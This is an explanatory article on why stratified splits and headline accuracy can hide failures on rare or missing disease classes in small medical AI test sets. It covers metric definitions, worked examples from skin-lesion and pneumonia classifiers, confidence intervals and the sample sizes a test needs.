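# Rare classes and unidentified covariates in small medical AI test sets: why a stratified split is not enough

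## What a test set measures and what a stratified split does

A medical AI classifier is a program that takes data about a patient, such as a photograph of a mole or a chest X-ray, and picks one of a fixed set of answers. To build one, developers collect past cases for which doctors already know the right answer, often from a biopsy. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the known ones as closely as possible. The trained program is called a model. Anyone who wants to use the model needs to know how often it will be right about patients it was not trained on. The standard way to find out is to keep some of the known cases out of training, run the finished model on them, and count how many it gets right.

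The training data are the cases used to train a model, and the test set is the cases kept back. The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, defines test data in its AI glossary as data that the algorithm never receives during training. Developers often set aside a third portion, the tuning data, for choosing between candidate models. Many machine-learning researchers call this portion "validation data", but in medicine "validation" usually means the final check, so readers who see "validation accuracy" have to check which meaning is intended. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, avoids the ambiguity by using "evaluation data" for the final check.

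Keeping test cases separate from training cases matters because a model flexible enough to classify images can also fit chance patterns in its training cases, which makes its score on those cases too high. The test score also becomes too high, though more slowly, when developers repeatedly check it and change the model in response. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) treats a test set that has guided such decisions as development data, even if it is still labelled a test set.

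### The score as an estimate

A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 skin images, one per patient, of which 20 show a rare cancer. A class is one of the answers a model can give or a case can truly have, and the two classes here are "cancer" and "not cancer". The cancer's prevalence, its share of the cases, is 2%. The target population is the patients on whom doctors mean to use the model, and the cancer's share among them is its natural prevalence. The natural prevalence may be very different from 2%, since a specialist clinic's archive will usually hold a larger share of cancers than a family doctor would see.

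A covariate is any feature of a patient, image or hospital, other than the class, that may affect whether the model is right. Collins and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a model's inputs, but a feature can affect the model's answer without being an input. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the international forum of medical device regulators (IMDRF), lists clinical examples, such as demographics and disease conditions, and non-clinical ones: the imaging equipment, its settings and the site. Cases that share a value of one or more covariates, such as all the images from one camera, form a subgroup.

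What a hospital wants to know is the model's error rate across the whole target population. Nobody can observe that number, so developers estimate it from the test set. In the notation of Baygin and colleagues, slightly simplified:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f(X))\big] \qquad\qquad \hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ a patient's data and $Y$ the true class. The loss $L$ is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The left side is the average loss over patients drawn from the target population, and the right side is the average over the $n$ cases in the test set. The test-set average can differ from the population average by chance, because $n$ is finite, and collecting more cases of the same sort shrinks that error. It can also differ because the test cases differ from the target population, and more cases of the same sort don't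 correct that. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, a set of principles for manufacturers on the UK government's website, addresses both problems by recommending that the test data include the relevant characteristics of the intended patients, in a sample of adequate size.

For most diagnostic models, the test cases must also come from new patients, not just be new images of patients in the training data. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CheXNet, a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. In the first version of the CheXNet paper, the data were split without regard to patient, so X-rays of the same people appeared in both the training and test sets, and the score overestimated performance on real data. The invented dataset avoids this problem because each patient has only one image.

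### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 images form the test set, that 4 of them show the cancer, and that the model gives these answers:

| | Model answers "cancer" | Model answers "not cancer" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly cancer | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Truly not cancer | 10 | 186 | 196 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers also call recall, is the share of true cancers that the model assigns to the cancer class, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of the other cases that it does not assign to that class, here 186 of 196, or 94.9%. Accuracy is the share of all cases it classifies correctly, here 189 of 200, or 94.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the sensitivities of all classes, so a class with 4 cases counts as much as one with 196. With two classes, the specificity is the sensitivity for "not cancer", so the balanced accuracy is (75 +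 94.9) / 2, or about 85%.

These four figures depend on a threshold. Most models produce a score for each image, and the developers choose the score above which the answer becomes "cancer". Lowering the threshold can't reduce sensitivity or increase specificity, and it usually trades some specificity for sensitivity. The ROC curve plots this trade-off over all thresholds. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The test set above contains 4 × 196 = 784 pairs of one cancer and one other image. If the cancer has the higher score in 745 of them, the AUC is 0.95. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

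Some of these metrics change with prevalence and others do not, as Baygin and colleagues show with two constructed groups of patients. One group has 100 positive and 100 negative cases, and the other has 100 positive and 1,900 negative. The model's scores within each class follow the same distribution in both groups, so sensitivity (68%), specificity (96%) and AUC (0.934) are the same. Accuracy, calculated from their counts, rises from 82% in the first group to 94.6% in the second, although the model and threshold are unchanged. Precision, the share of positive answers that are correct, falls from 94.4% to 47.2%. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the mix of classes.

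### Dividing the images by class

The mix of classes in a test set depends on how the developers divided the data. The simplest way is to draw 200 of the 1,000 images at random. Such a draw contains 4 of the 20 cancers on average, but the probability of getting exactly 4 is only about 22%. In roughly 7% of draws the test set has one cancer or none, and in about 3% it has eight or more. With a single cancer in the test set, the measured sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%. Having eight makes the test somewhat better but leaves 12 cancers for training instead of 16.

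A stratified split removes this lottery. It is a division into training and test data that keeps the proportions of chosen classes or covariates the same in each part, and for the skin images it goes like this:

1. Sort the images by class, which gives a pile of 20 cancers and a pile of 980 others. Each pile is a stratum.
2. Shuffle each pile and cut it in the same proportion, 80 to 20. The cancers divide into 16 and 4, the others into 784 and 196.
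3. Where the proportion does not come out in whole cases, round. A pile of 23 cancers would call for 4.6 in the test set, so it gets 4 or 5.
4. Join the larger pieces into a training set of 800 and the smaller ones into a test set of 200.

Both parts now have a cancer prevalence of exactly 2%. Every shuffle puts 4 cancers in the test set, but which 4 still depends on chance.

A developer can also stratify by recorded covariates. To stratify by class and sex together, the developer sorts the images into four groups: women with the cancer, men with it, women without it, and men without it. The stratified splitter in scikit-learn, a widely used free library for machine learning, uses only the class label, according to scikit-learn's *StratifiedKFold* page, so anyone who wants to stratify by more variables has to combine them into one label first.

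Stratifying by several variables at once leaves few rare cases in each stratum. Two sexes, three age bands and five clinics make 30 strata for the cancer class, which has only 20 cases. If one case in five goes to the test set, a stratum needs 5 cancers to supply one test case without rounding. A stratum with one or two cancers would supply 0.2 or 0.4 of a case, which rounds to zero. If every stratum were that small, rounding to the nearest whole number would leave no cancers in the test set.

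Images that can carry several diagnoses, like a chest X-ray with both pneumonia and fluid, raise the same difficulty because the diagnoses can combine in many ways. Scikit-multilearn's *Multi-label data stratification* reports that careless splitting can leave a label with no training examples or send as much as 70% of the examples of a pair of labels to the test set. It describes a method called iterative stratification, which aims for a good balance of labels and of combinations of up to a chosen number of labels, without requiring an exact match in every subset.

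### Cross-validation

A single split tests the model on only 4 of the 20 cancers. Cross-validation tests every image once. The developer divides the dataset into $k$ parts, or folds, commonly five or ten, trains a model on all but one of them, tests it on the one left out, and repeats the process until every fold has been the test set. Stratified cross-validation divides each class evenly among the folds, so with five folds, each fold of the skin images contains 4 cancers and 196 other images.

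The 20 answers are a real gain over 4, but they come from five different models, each with its own training data, and developers usually train another model on all the data before release. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds shows how much the result depends on how the data are split, but it adds no patients.

The scikit-learn user guide page *Cross-validation* shows what can go wrong without stratifying. Its example splits 50 cases, 45 of a common class and 5 of a rare one, into three folds. Stratified folds contain 2, 2 and 1 of the rare cases. Plain folds contain 0, 0 and 5, so two of the three tests include no rare cases, and the third evaluates a model whose training data had none. The example is harsh because the cases are ordered by class and the plain splitter does not shuffle them by default. Shuffling would usually give a less extreme split, but with 5 rare cases, a fold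 with no rare cases remains quite possible.

### What stratifying is good for

When a fold has no cases of a class, sensitivity for that class is zero divided by zero and there are no pairs to compare for AUC, so the software returns an error or an undefined value. The developers of scikit-learn say in the same guide that they introduced stratified sampling to work around such "engineering problems rather than solve a statistical one". By contrast, Asif, Rajpoot and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Launching AI Algorithms for Cellular Pathology into Clinical & Pharmaceutical Orbits*, advise developers to keep class ratios equal across the parts because this helps avoid over- and underestimating performance.

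That advice has some merit. Accuracy moves with the class mix, so fixing the mix removes one source of noise and makes two models tested on different splits easier to compare. Baygin and colleagues illustrate the effect with 120 invented cases, 20 of them positive. Over 20 random splits, each holding out 15% of the cases, accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. Over 20 repetitions of stratified five-fold cross-validation, the average was nearly the same, about 88%, and the standard deviation fell to 1.2 points. Stratifying does not explain the whole drop, since every repetition of cross-validation tests all 120 cases and each random split tested only 18. The scikit-learn guide also warns that stratification makes the folds resemble one another, so the variation between them no longer reflects how uncertain the performance is when a class is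 rare.

A stratified split preserves the class proportions of the dataset, which may differ from those of the target population. If 2% of the archive's images show the cancer but only 0.2% of the target population has it, both parts of the split will still have 2%. Stratifying by class also doesn't keep a patient's images in the same part of the split. Where patients have several images each, Baygin and colleagues make keeping them together the priority and balance the classes only as far as that allows.

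Even when the split goes exactly to plan, two questions remain about the skin images. The first is whether 4 cancers are enough. With so few, each missed cancer lowers the measured sensitivity by 25 percentage points, and the confidence interval, the range that expresses how far chance may have shifted the figure, will be wide. Using the familiar 80 to 20 ratio does not ensure that the test set has enough cases. Brajovic and colleagues know of no common strategy for choosing the size of a test set, and Baygin and colleagues point out that the same ratio can be adequate for 100,000 independent cases but unusable for 50 patients of whom five are positive.

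The 20 cancers may also differ in ways that nobody recorded. Brajovic and colleagues advise collecting whatever background data is easy to get and lawful to keep, because it is often impossible to collect once the dataset is final. Even a careful team will miss something. When an unrecorded feature divides a class into subgroups on which the model performs differently, researchers call this hidden stratification, which is unrelated to a stratified split. Suppose that 5 of the 20 cancers lack the usual dark pigment, but no one recorded which. The splitting program has no column to sort them by, so the 4 cancers in the test set may include several of these or none.

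## How a high overall score hides failure on a rare or missing disease class

A program that labeled all 200 skin images in the invented test set "not cancer" would miss all four cancers but be right about the other 196 images, an accuracy of 98%. The model that found three of the four cancers had a lower accuracy, 94.5%. Accuracy counts every case equally, so a disease with few cases has little effect on it.

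### Accuracy as a weighted average of sensitivities

Suppose a test set of $n$ cases contains $n_k$ cases of class $k$, and the model gets $c_k$ of them right. The model's sensitivity for the class is $c_k/n_k$, and the prevalence of the class in the test set is $n_k/n$. Adding up the right answers and dividing by $n$ gives the accuracy:

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}c_k=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\frac{c_k}{n_k}=\sum_{k}\pi_k\,\mathrm{Se}_k$$

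Here $\pi_k$ is the prevalence and $\mathrm{Se}_k$ is the sensitivity. For the skin model, the sum is 0.98 × 94.9% + 0.02 × 75%, so the images without cancer contribute 93 percentage points of its accuracy and the cancers contribute 1.5. If the model missed every cancer, its accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points, and three fewer false alarms would bring it back to 94.5%.

A stratified split sets each weight $\pi_k$ to the class's share of the whole dataset. A disease that supplies 2% of the images can therefore contribute at most 2 percentage points to overall accuracy, even when the split is exact.

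### The least a group can score

The overall accuracy does put a floor under the accuracy for any one group of cases. A model with accuracy $A$ makes $(1-A)n$ errors on the test set, and a group that makes up a share $s$ of the test set has $sn$ cases. In the worst case every error falls inside the group. Dividing the errors by the group's cases gives its error rate, so:

$$A_{\text{group}}\;\ge\;\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{1-A}{s}\right)$$

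A model with 95% accuracy on the test set must be right on at least 75% of any group that makes up a fifth of the set, and on at least half of any group that makes up a tenth. It can be wrong on every case in a group that makes up a twentieth, because that group is only 5% of the set. The group can be a disease class, in which case its accuracy is the sensitivity for that class. It can also be the patients of one hospital, or people with a feature nobody recorded.

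HAM10000 is a public collection of 10,015 skin images taken through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that cuts reflections from the skin. Its class sizes are typical of medical data. The table applies the formula to a test set with the same class mix as HAM10000, using the class shares given in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*.

| Class | Share of images | Lowest sensitivity possible at 95% accuracy |
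|---|---|---|
| Moles (nevi) | 66.95% | 92.5% |
| Melanoma | 11.11% | 55.0% |
| Benign keratosis-like lesions | 10.97% | 54.4% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5.13% | 2.5% |
| Actinic keratosis and intraepithelial carcinoma | 3.27% | 0% |
| Vascular lesions | 1.42% | 0% |
| Dermatofibroma | 1.15% | 0% |

Each row holds separately. A model can't reach all of these minimums at once, because the overall accuracy fixes the total number of errors, and each error on a melanoma leaves one fewer for dermatofibromas. But a model that missed every vascular lesion and every dermatofibroma, and got everything else right, would still score 97.4%. Guaranteeing a sensitivity of even 80% for dermatofibroma would require an overall accuracy of about 99.8%.

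Most models do better on their small classes than the formula's worst case. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* reports a more typical pattern for a combination of models with 91.47% accuracy on eight skin diagnoses. Sensitivity was 98.52% for moles, 78.61% for actinic keratosis and 76.19% for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The paper attributes the two low figures to the lesions' resemblance to other classes and to a shortage of training images. When a disease has few images, the model learns it less well, and the resulting errors have little effect on the overall score.

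### A pneumonia classifier with one MERS image

Alsalamah, Althenayan and colleagues (2026), in *VHealth-MFusion*, describe a classifier that combines a chest X-ray with the patient's clinical record to identify the cause of a lung infection. They report 97.2% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for an earlier model on the same data. They used stratified sampling to split the images into roughly 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing.

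| Class | Images in dataset | Test images | Sensitivity in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 490 | 73 | 96% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 249 | 37 | 97% |
| Adenovirus | 16 | 3 | 67% |
| Influenza | 81 | 12 | 92% |
| COVID-19, Dubai | 1,219 | 183 | 98% |
| COVID-19, Saudi Arabia | 630 | 94 | 98% |
| MERS-CoV | 1 | 0 | – |

The dataset has only one image for MERS-CoV, the virus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome. Fifteen percent of one image rounds to zero, so the image went into the training set and the test set had none. Alsalamah and colleagues acknowledge that they can't report any performance for this class, and say they kept it to preserve the dataset's list of diseases. Yet in the abstract they list MERS-CoV among the categories in the dataset used for evaluation, and in the discussion they refer to its precision and recall, which can't be calculated without test images. A hospital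 that read only the abstract could easily conclude that someone had tested the model on MERS.

The model correctly classified two of the three test images of adenovirus, a common respiratory virus. The sensitivities in the table imply that it classified 390 or 391 of all 402 test images correctly. If it had missed all three adenovirus images, its accuracy would have fallen by half a percentage point, to 96.5% or 96.8%, and the paper could still have reported an improvement on the earlier model's 95.9%. Two correct out of three is also weak evidence that the model can recognize adenovirus, because it is consistent with almost any true sensitivity.

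To help the rare classes, the researchers added synthetic examples and altered copies of images during training, and gave errors on rare classes more weight. These methods may improve a model, but they don't add patients to the test set.

Two other features of the test make the 97% accuracy harder to interpret. First, 277 of the 402 test images are of COVID-19, split into two classes by country, and the clinical data available to the model included the patient's geographic region. The model may therefore have needed little medical skill to tell the two COVID-19 classes apart. Second, the paper also reports a sensitivity of 97%, but the plain average of the six class sensitivities is 91%. An average weighted by class size would be 97%, which by the formula for $A$ is the same as the accuracy. The other models in the comparison have sensitivities several points below their accuracies, which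 a weighted average could not produce, so the comparison may mix two kinds of average.

### How classes disappear before the test

MERS-CoV appeared in the paper's tables, but rarer diseases can be missing from a test set entirely. When 15% of the data goes to the test set, a class needs seven cases to supply one test case without rounding up, and many rare diseases in a hospital's archive have fewer. Developers often drop these diseases before splitting the data, or merge them into a broader class such as "other".

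Merging diseases into one class does little harm when doctors would treat them all alike, but it matters more when one is urgent and the rest are not. The sensitivity for a merged class is a weighted average of the sensitivities for its parts, so the formula for the lowest possible score also applies to each disease within the class. If a dangerous tumour makes up 5% of the "other" class, a model can recognise 95% of the class and still miss every case of that tumour. Merging also removes the separate tumour label needed to check for this.

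Individual cases can also be excluded from a class that remains in the dataset. Anghel, Anghel and colleagues (2026), in *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, advise clinical researchers to set the rules for including and excluding patients before collecting data, because these rules determine which population the dataset represents. There may be a good reason for each exclusion, such as a blurred image that is hard to label, an inconclusive biopsy, or a diagnosis that experts disagree about. But together, these exclusions tend to remove the difficult cases and leave the typical ones.

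Medical researchers call the resulting error spectrum bias. It arises when the cases used to evaluate a diagnostic test cover a different range of severity and appearance from the patients who will later have the test. The concept is older than image classifiers and also applies to blood tests and doctors' judgement. A test's sensitivity depends on which cases of the disease are in the sample, although it is often treated as a fixed property, unaffected by how common the disease is.

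In a study of 206 melanomas reported in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a single image was enough to recognise 78.6% of the melanomas that doctors diagnosed at the first examination, but only 40.8% of those they found later by monitoring moles over time. Most of the second group had not developed the usual signs of melanoma, and doctors could detect them only by comparing images side by side. A test set drawn from the first group would give nearly twice the sensitivity of one drawn from the second. Stratifying by class would not correct this, because both groups have the label "melanoma".

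### What models do with diseases left out of training

A classifier with a fixed list of answers has to choose one of them even when the patient's disease is not on the list. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a public archive of skin images, tested this situation in a 2019 competition. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The organisers supplied 25,331 training images covering eight diagnoses, mainly moles, skin cancers and benign growths. The test set of 8,238 images also included conditions absent from the training data, such as scars, eczema and psoriasis, which the organisers grouped in a ninth class called "not trained".

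The competitors knew that unfamiliar diseases would appear and could design their algorithms to flag them. Sixty-four teams submitted 129 algorithms that used images alone. The best balanced accuracy was 82.0% on test images from HAM10000, which an earlier competition had used as a benchmark. On images from a Barcelona hospital, which the organisers chose to reflect everyday practice more closely, the best balanced accuracy was 58.8%.

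Most of the drop came from more varied images of diseases the algorithms had trained on, rather than from the missing class. Across all submissions, median balanced accuracy was 68% on the HAM10000 images and 49% on the Barcelona images when the ninth class was excluded. Including it lowered the Barcelona figure to 42%.

The 25 best algorithms were right on average for 11% of the images of diseases they had not been trained on, about what random guessing among nine answers would give. They classified 47.1% of these images as malignant, most often as basal cell carcinoma, perhaps because that cancer and many of the unfamiliar lesions are pink. If doctors had followed the algorithms, many patients with scars or eczema would have had unnecessary biopsies. The winning team had gathered extra images of healthy skin, warts and cysts to prepare for this class, yet the top algorithm recognised only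 1.6% of the images in it.

Combalia and colleagues also had 18 dermatologists classify a sample of the test images. The dermatologists got 26% of the ninth class right, compared with 6% for the algorithms. The algorithms did better than the dermatologists on most of the eight diagnoses in the training data. A test limited to those eight would have made the software look better than specialists and hidden the one class on which it was clearly worse.

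The algorithms also failed on some images from classes they had been trained on. The 25 best algorithms recognised 71% of melanomas with brown pigment and 46% of those without it. On images from one HAM10000 source, they recognised 99% of the moles and none of the melanomas. Although the test was unusually demanding, its organisers excluded borderline melanocytic lesions, which fall between a mole and a melanoma.

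### Recent models on rare diseases

The 2019 algorithms are old by the standards of the field, and their most obvious limitation is a fixed list of diseases. A general-purpose language model can answer in free text, so it can name a disease that no developer listed. Two evaluations from 2026 give some idea of how well such models do.

*MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models that accept both text and images. Its 1,756 questions came from published case reports covering 403 rare diseases, with the diagnosis and other giveaways removed from the text. On the diagnosis questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 76.6 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 75.9, and the best model specialised in medicine scored 52.0. An answer that misses the exact disease can still earn up to 20 points, so these scores are not quite accuracies, and a score of 76.6 requires an exact match on at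 least 71% of the questions. Planning treatment was harder, and the best score was GPT-5's 49.2.

Ning and colleagues did not ask the models the same kind of questions about common diseases, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from rarity. The reports date from 2005 to 2025, and some may have been in the models' training data, which would raise the scores. Newer models probably score higher too. Whichever model is tested, there are only about four questions per disease (1,756 questions on 403 diseases), divided among four kinds of task. The average score may be a fair measure of performance on rare diseases as a group, but it gives almost no information about any particular one.

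*RareLens* (2026) describes a system that combines the reasoning of several language models and tests it on 8,567 cases. Once the models had the results of follow-up examinations, the system's first-choice diagnosis was right in 88.4% of cases and GPT-5's in 81.0%. These are strong results for diseases that many doctors never see. But the system was wrong in 11.6% of cases, so it could have missed every case of any one disease that makes up less than 11.6% of the total. That likely includes nearly all of the rare diseases tested. Results in *RareLens* also show some variation by medical specialty, with the system ranking first in 30 of 38 specialties at follow-up.

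### Does balanced accuracy solve the problem?

Balanced accuracy gives every class the same weight, and the ISIC organisers ranked the algorithms by it because ordinary accuracy depends so heavily on which diagnoses are common. It exposes weak classes that are present in the test. The pneumonia classifier has a balanced accuracy of 91% and an ordinary accuracy of 97%, and the difference comes largely from adenovirus. If the model had missed all three adenovirus images, balanced accuracy would have fallen by 11 points to 80%, while ordinary accuracy would have fallen by half a point.

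A drawback of balanced accuracy is that each adenovirus image now moves the result by more than 5 points. Balanced accuracy also becomes less sensitive to any one disease as the number of classes grows. With $K$ classes, each has a weight of $1/K$, and substituting this for $s$ in the earlier formula gives a minimum sensitivity of $1-K(1-B)$ for balanced accuracy $B$. At a balanced accuracy of 95%, the minimum is 90% with two classes, 60% with eight and zero with twenty. A model for 400 diseases could have a balanced accuracy of 95% and fail completely on 20 of them.

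If a class is missing from the test set altogether, its sensitivity is undefined, and the overall score depends on how the software handles that. Scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score* function takes the true classes of the test cases and the model's answers, but has no setting for a list of the diseases the model is meant to recognise. A disease that appears in neither the true classes nor the answers is therefore left out of the average, and the score doesn't show that it is missing.

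If a test set contains no cases of a disease but the model predicts it anyway, recall for that disease is still undefined. In a note to scikit-learn's developers, the computer scientist Fabrizio Sebastiani points out that counting this recall as 1 gives a different result from leaving it out. He proposes an alternative measure that equals balanced accuracy in ordinary cases and is also defined when a class is empty. A defined number would make software more predictable, but it would not measure how the model performs on the missing disease.

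The F1 score is less predictable. For one class it is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and researchers often report its unweighted average over classes, called macro F1. According to scikit-learn's *f1_score* page, the average by default covers every class that occurs among the true classes or the model's answers. For the pneumonia classifier, the six tested classes give a macro F1 of 0.92. A single wrong answer of "MERS-CoV" would add a seventh class with an F1 of zero and lower the average to about 0.79. A developer can also list the absent class by hand. If the model never gives it as an answer, its F1 is undefined, and scikit-learn by default counts it as 0 and issues a warning. The developer can instead count it as 1 or leave it out, so the same 402 answers can produce a macro F1 of 0.79, 0.93 or 0.92.

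A missing class is more noticeable when the developer computes AUC. If a two-class test set contains only one class, scikit-learn's AUC function has returned "not a number" and a warning since *Version 1.6* (2024). With more than two classes, the function takes its list of classes from the true labels in the test data unless the developer supplies one, according to scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* page. A seven-class model tested on six classes therefore produces seven columns of scores for a list of six. The easy solution is to delete the extra column, which gives a normal-looking AUC for the six remaining classes.

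The pneumonia classifier's test set contained no MERS patients, so no choice of metric or setting can show how often the model recognises them. Its balanced accuracy over all seven classes would be 78% if it recognised no MERS patients and 92% if it recognised all of them, and the test results are equally consistent with both.

Leaving out a class can reverse a comparison between models. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports a balanced accuracy of 65.0% on the ISIC 2019 test set after removing images of diseases the model was not trained on, and compares it with the competition winner's 63.6%. The paper warns that the two evaluations differ, but concludes that its model is "at least on par" with the winner. The winner's figure is an average over nine classes, including one for the untrained diseases, where its sensitivity was close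 to zero. If that sensitivity was the 1.6% that Combalia and colleagues give for the top algorithm, the winner averaged about 71% on the eight classes that both evaluations covered, about 6 points higher than the paper's model.

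## How many cases of each class a test needs

In the invented skin test, the model found 3 of 4 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 75%. Suppose its true sensitivity, the share it would find among all cancers in the target population, is 80%. With 4 cancers, the measured sensitivity can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so it can't equal 80%. The model would find all 4 cancers in about 41% of such tests, 3 in another 41%, and 2 or fewer in 18%. A much worse model, with a true sensitivity of 50%, would still find 3 or 4 of them in 31% of tests.

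Statisticians call this variation sampling error. It arises because a test contains some patients and not others, and its typical size is the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a measured sensitivity is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true sensitivity and $n$ is the number of cases in the class, not in the whole test set. For a true sensitivity of 80%, the standard error is 20 percentage points with 4 cancers and 2 points with 400. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

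### The confidence interval for a proportion

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the test results by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Nobody can tell from the test alone whether a particular interval contains the true value.

The simplest method, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured proportion, with the standard error calculated from the measured proportion in place of the unknown $p$. It fails when there are few cases. The pneumonia classifier described earlier got 2 of 3 adenovirus images right, which gives a Wald interval from 13% to 120%. If it had got all 3 right, the interval would have had zero width.

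The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It includes every possible true value $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured proportion, with the standard error worked out from that $p$. Solving for the two ends gives:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The measured proportion is $\hat p$, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 2 of 3 correct, $\hat p$ is 0.667 and $z^2/n$ is 1.28. The middle of the interval is (0.667 + 0.640) / 2.28 = 0.573, and the distance to each end is 1.96 × 0.425 / 2.28 = 0.365. The interval runs from about 21% to 94%, so the classifier may miss anywhere from one in sixteen adenovirus infections to four in five.

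The next table shows how the interval narrows when a model with a measured sensitivity of 90% faces more cases of the disease.

| Cases of the disease | Found by the model | 95% interval for sensitivity | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% | 39 |
| 30 | 27 | 74% to 97% | 22 |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 12 |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% | 6 |

One test set can give a narrow interval for one figure and a very wide one for another. The skin model was right on 189 of 200 images, so the interval for its accuracy is 90% to 97%. It found 3 of the 4 cancers, so the interval for its sensitivity is 30% to 95%. A paper that reported only the accuracy interval would look precise, even though the test shows very little about how well the model finds cancer.

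### When the model makes no mistakes

A perfect score on a few cases is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model's true error rate on a disease is $e$, the chance that it gets $n$ independent cases right in a row is $(1-e)^n$. The largest error rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time solves:

$$(1-e)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A model that makes no errors on 30 cases may still have an error rate as high as about 10%. To bring that limit down to 1%, it would have to get 300 cases right with no errors. With fewer than about ten cases, the rule overstates the limit. For a model that detects 4 cancers out of 4, it gives a limit of 75%, while the exact formula gives 53%, which is still high.

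### How large the whole test must be

These counts all refer to cases of one disease. The number of patients a team must collect to get them depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that a group makes up a share $p$ of the target population and a team draws $n$ patients at random. Each patient falls outside the group with probability $1-p$, so the chance that the whole test contains nobody from it is:

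$$P(\text{absent})=(1-p)^n$$

A random sample of $n$ patients has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of containing no cases of a disease with prevalence $p$. At a prevalence of 1%, that chance is 37% with 100 patients, 13% with 200 and 5% with 300. If a skin cancer has a natural prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample of 200 patients has a 67% chance of containing no cancers. By the rule of three, keeping the chance below 5% takes about $3/p$ patients, which is 1,500 for this cancer. The same calculation applies to a group that nobody has labelled, such as patients with an unusual form of the disease.

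One case is only a little better than none. A random sample of $n$ patients contains $np$ cases on average, so a sample of $m/p$ patients contains $m$ cases on average, but it falls short of $m$ nearly half the time. The table gives the approximate number of patients needed to be 95% sure of getting at least $m$ cases.

| Cases wanted | Patients needed at 2% prevalence | Patients needed at 0.2% prevalence |
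|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 780 | 7,900 |
| 30 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 5,800 | 58,000 |
| 400 | 22,000 | 220,000 |

If the team sets aside a fifth of its patients for testing, it has to collect about five times as many patients as the test requires, even with a stratified split.

### What simulated tests show

The Wilson formula works for sensitivity, specificity and accuracy because each is a proportion of cases. For balanced accuracy and AUC, researchers often use the bootstrap. A computer draws cases from the original test set with replacement to make thousands of new test sets, so some cases appear more than once in a set and others not at all. It then calculates the metric on each set. In the simplest version, the interval is the range of the middle 95% of the results.

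André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, checked how well such intervals work at test-set sizes common in medicine. They used 19 trained models and 12 classification tasks with two to six classes, including skin images, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. For each of the 228 combinations, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's raw outputs and treated it as the truth, so they knew the true value each interval should contain. They then drew thousands of simulated test sets of each size, usually 10,000, and computed an interval from each. They recorded the width of the intervals and their coverage, which is how often they contained the true value.

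An interval 0.1 wide, such as 75% to 85%, typically required about 250 cases. That agrees with the standard error formula, which gives 246 cases for a model with 80% accuracy. An interval 0.05 wide required about 1,000 cases for balanced accuracy and more than 1,000 for AUC. With 10 cases, the median interval was about 0.5 wide.

The figure of 250 cases applies to a metric computed over the whole test set. Measuring the sensitivity for a single disease with the same precision takes about 250 cases of that disease, if the true sensitivity is near 80%. At a prevalence of 2%, a team would have to test about 12,500 patients to find that many cases.

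Width is only half of the problem, since a narrow interval is worse than useless if it usually misses the true value. For accuracy, intervals from about 50 cases had coverage of roughly 94%, close to the promised 95%. Balanced accuracy needed about three times as many cases to do as well. The standard error of balanced accuracy over $K$ classes helps to explain why:

$$\mathrm{SE}(B)=\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{k}\frac{\mathrm{Se}_k(1-\mathrm{Se}_k)}{n_k}}$$

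Each class contributes a term divided by its own number of cases, so the smallest class can dominate the sum. In the skin test, the 4 cancers account for 99.5% of the sum and the 196 other images for 0.5%, so adding a thousand images without cancer would hardly change it. The bootstrap can understate this uncertainty. If the model finds all 4 cancers, every resampled test set that contains a cancer will also show 100% sensitivity, and the bootstrap interval will have zero width. The Wilson interval for 4 of 4 runs from 51% to 100%.

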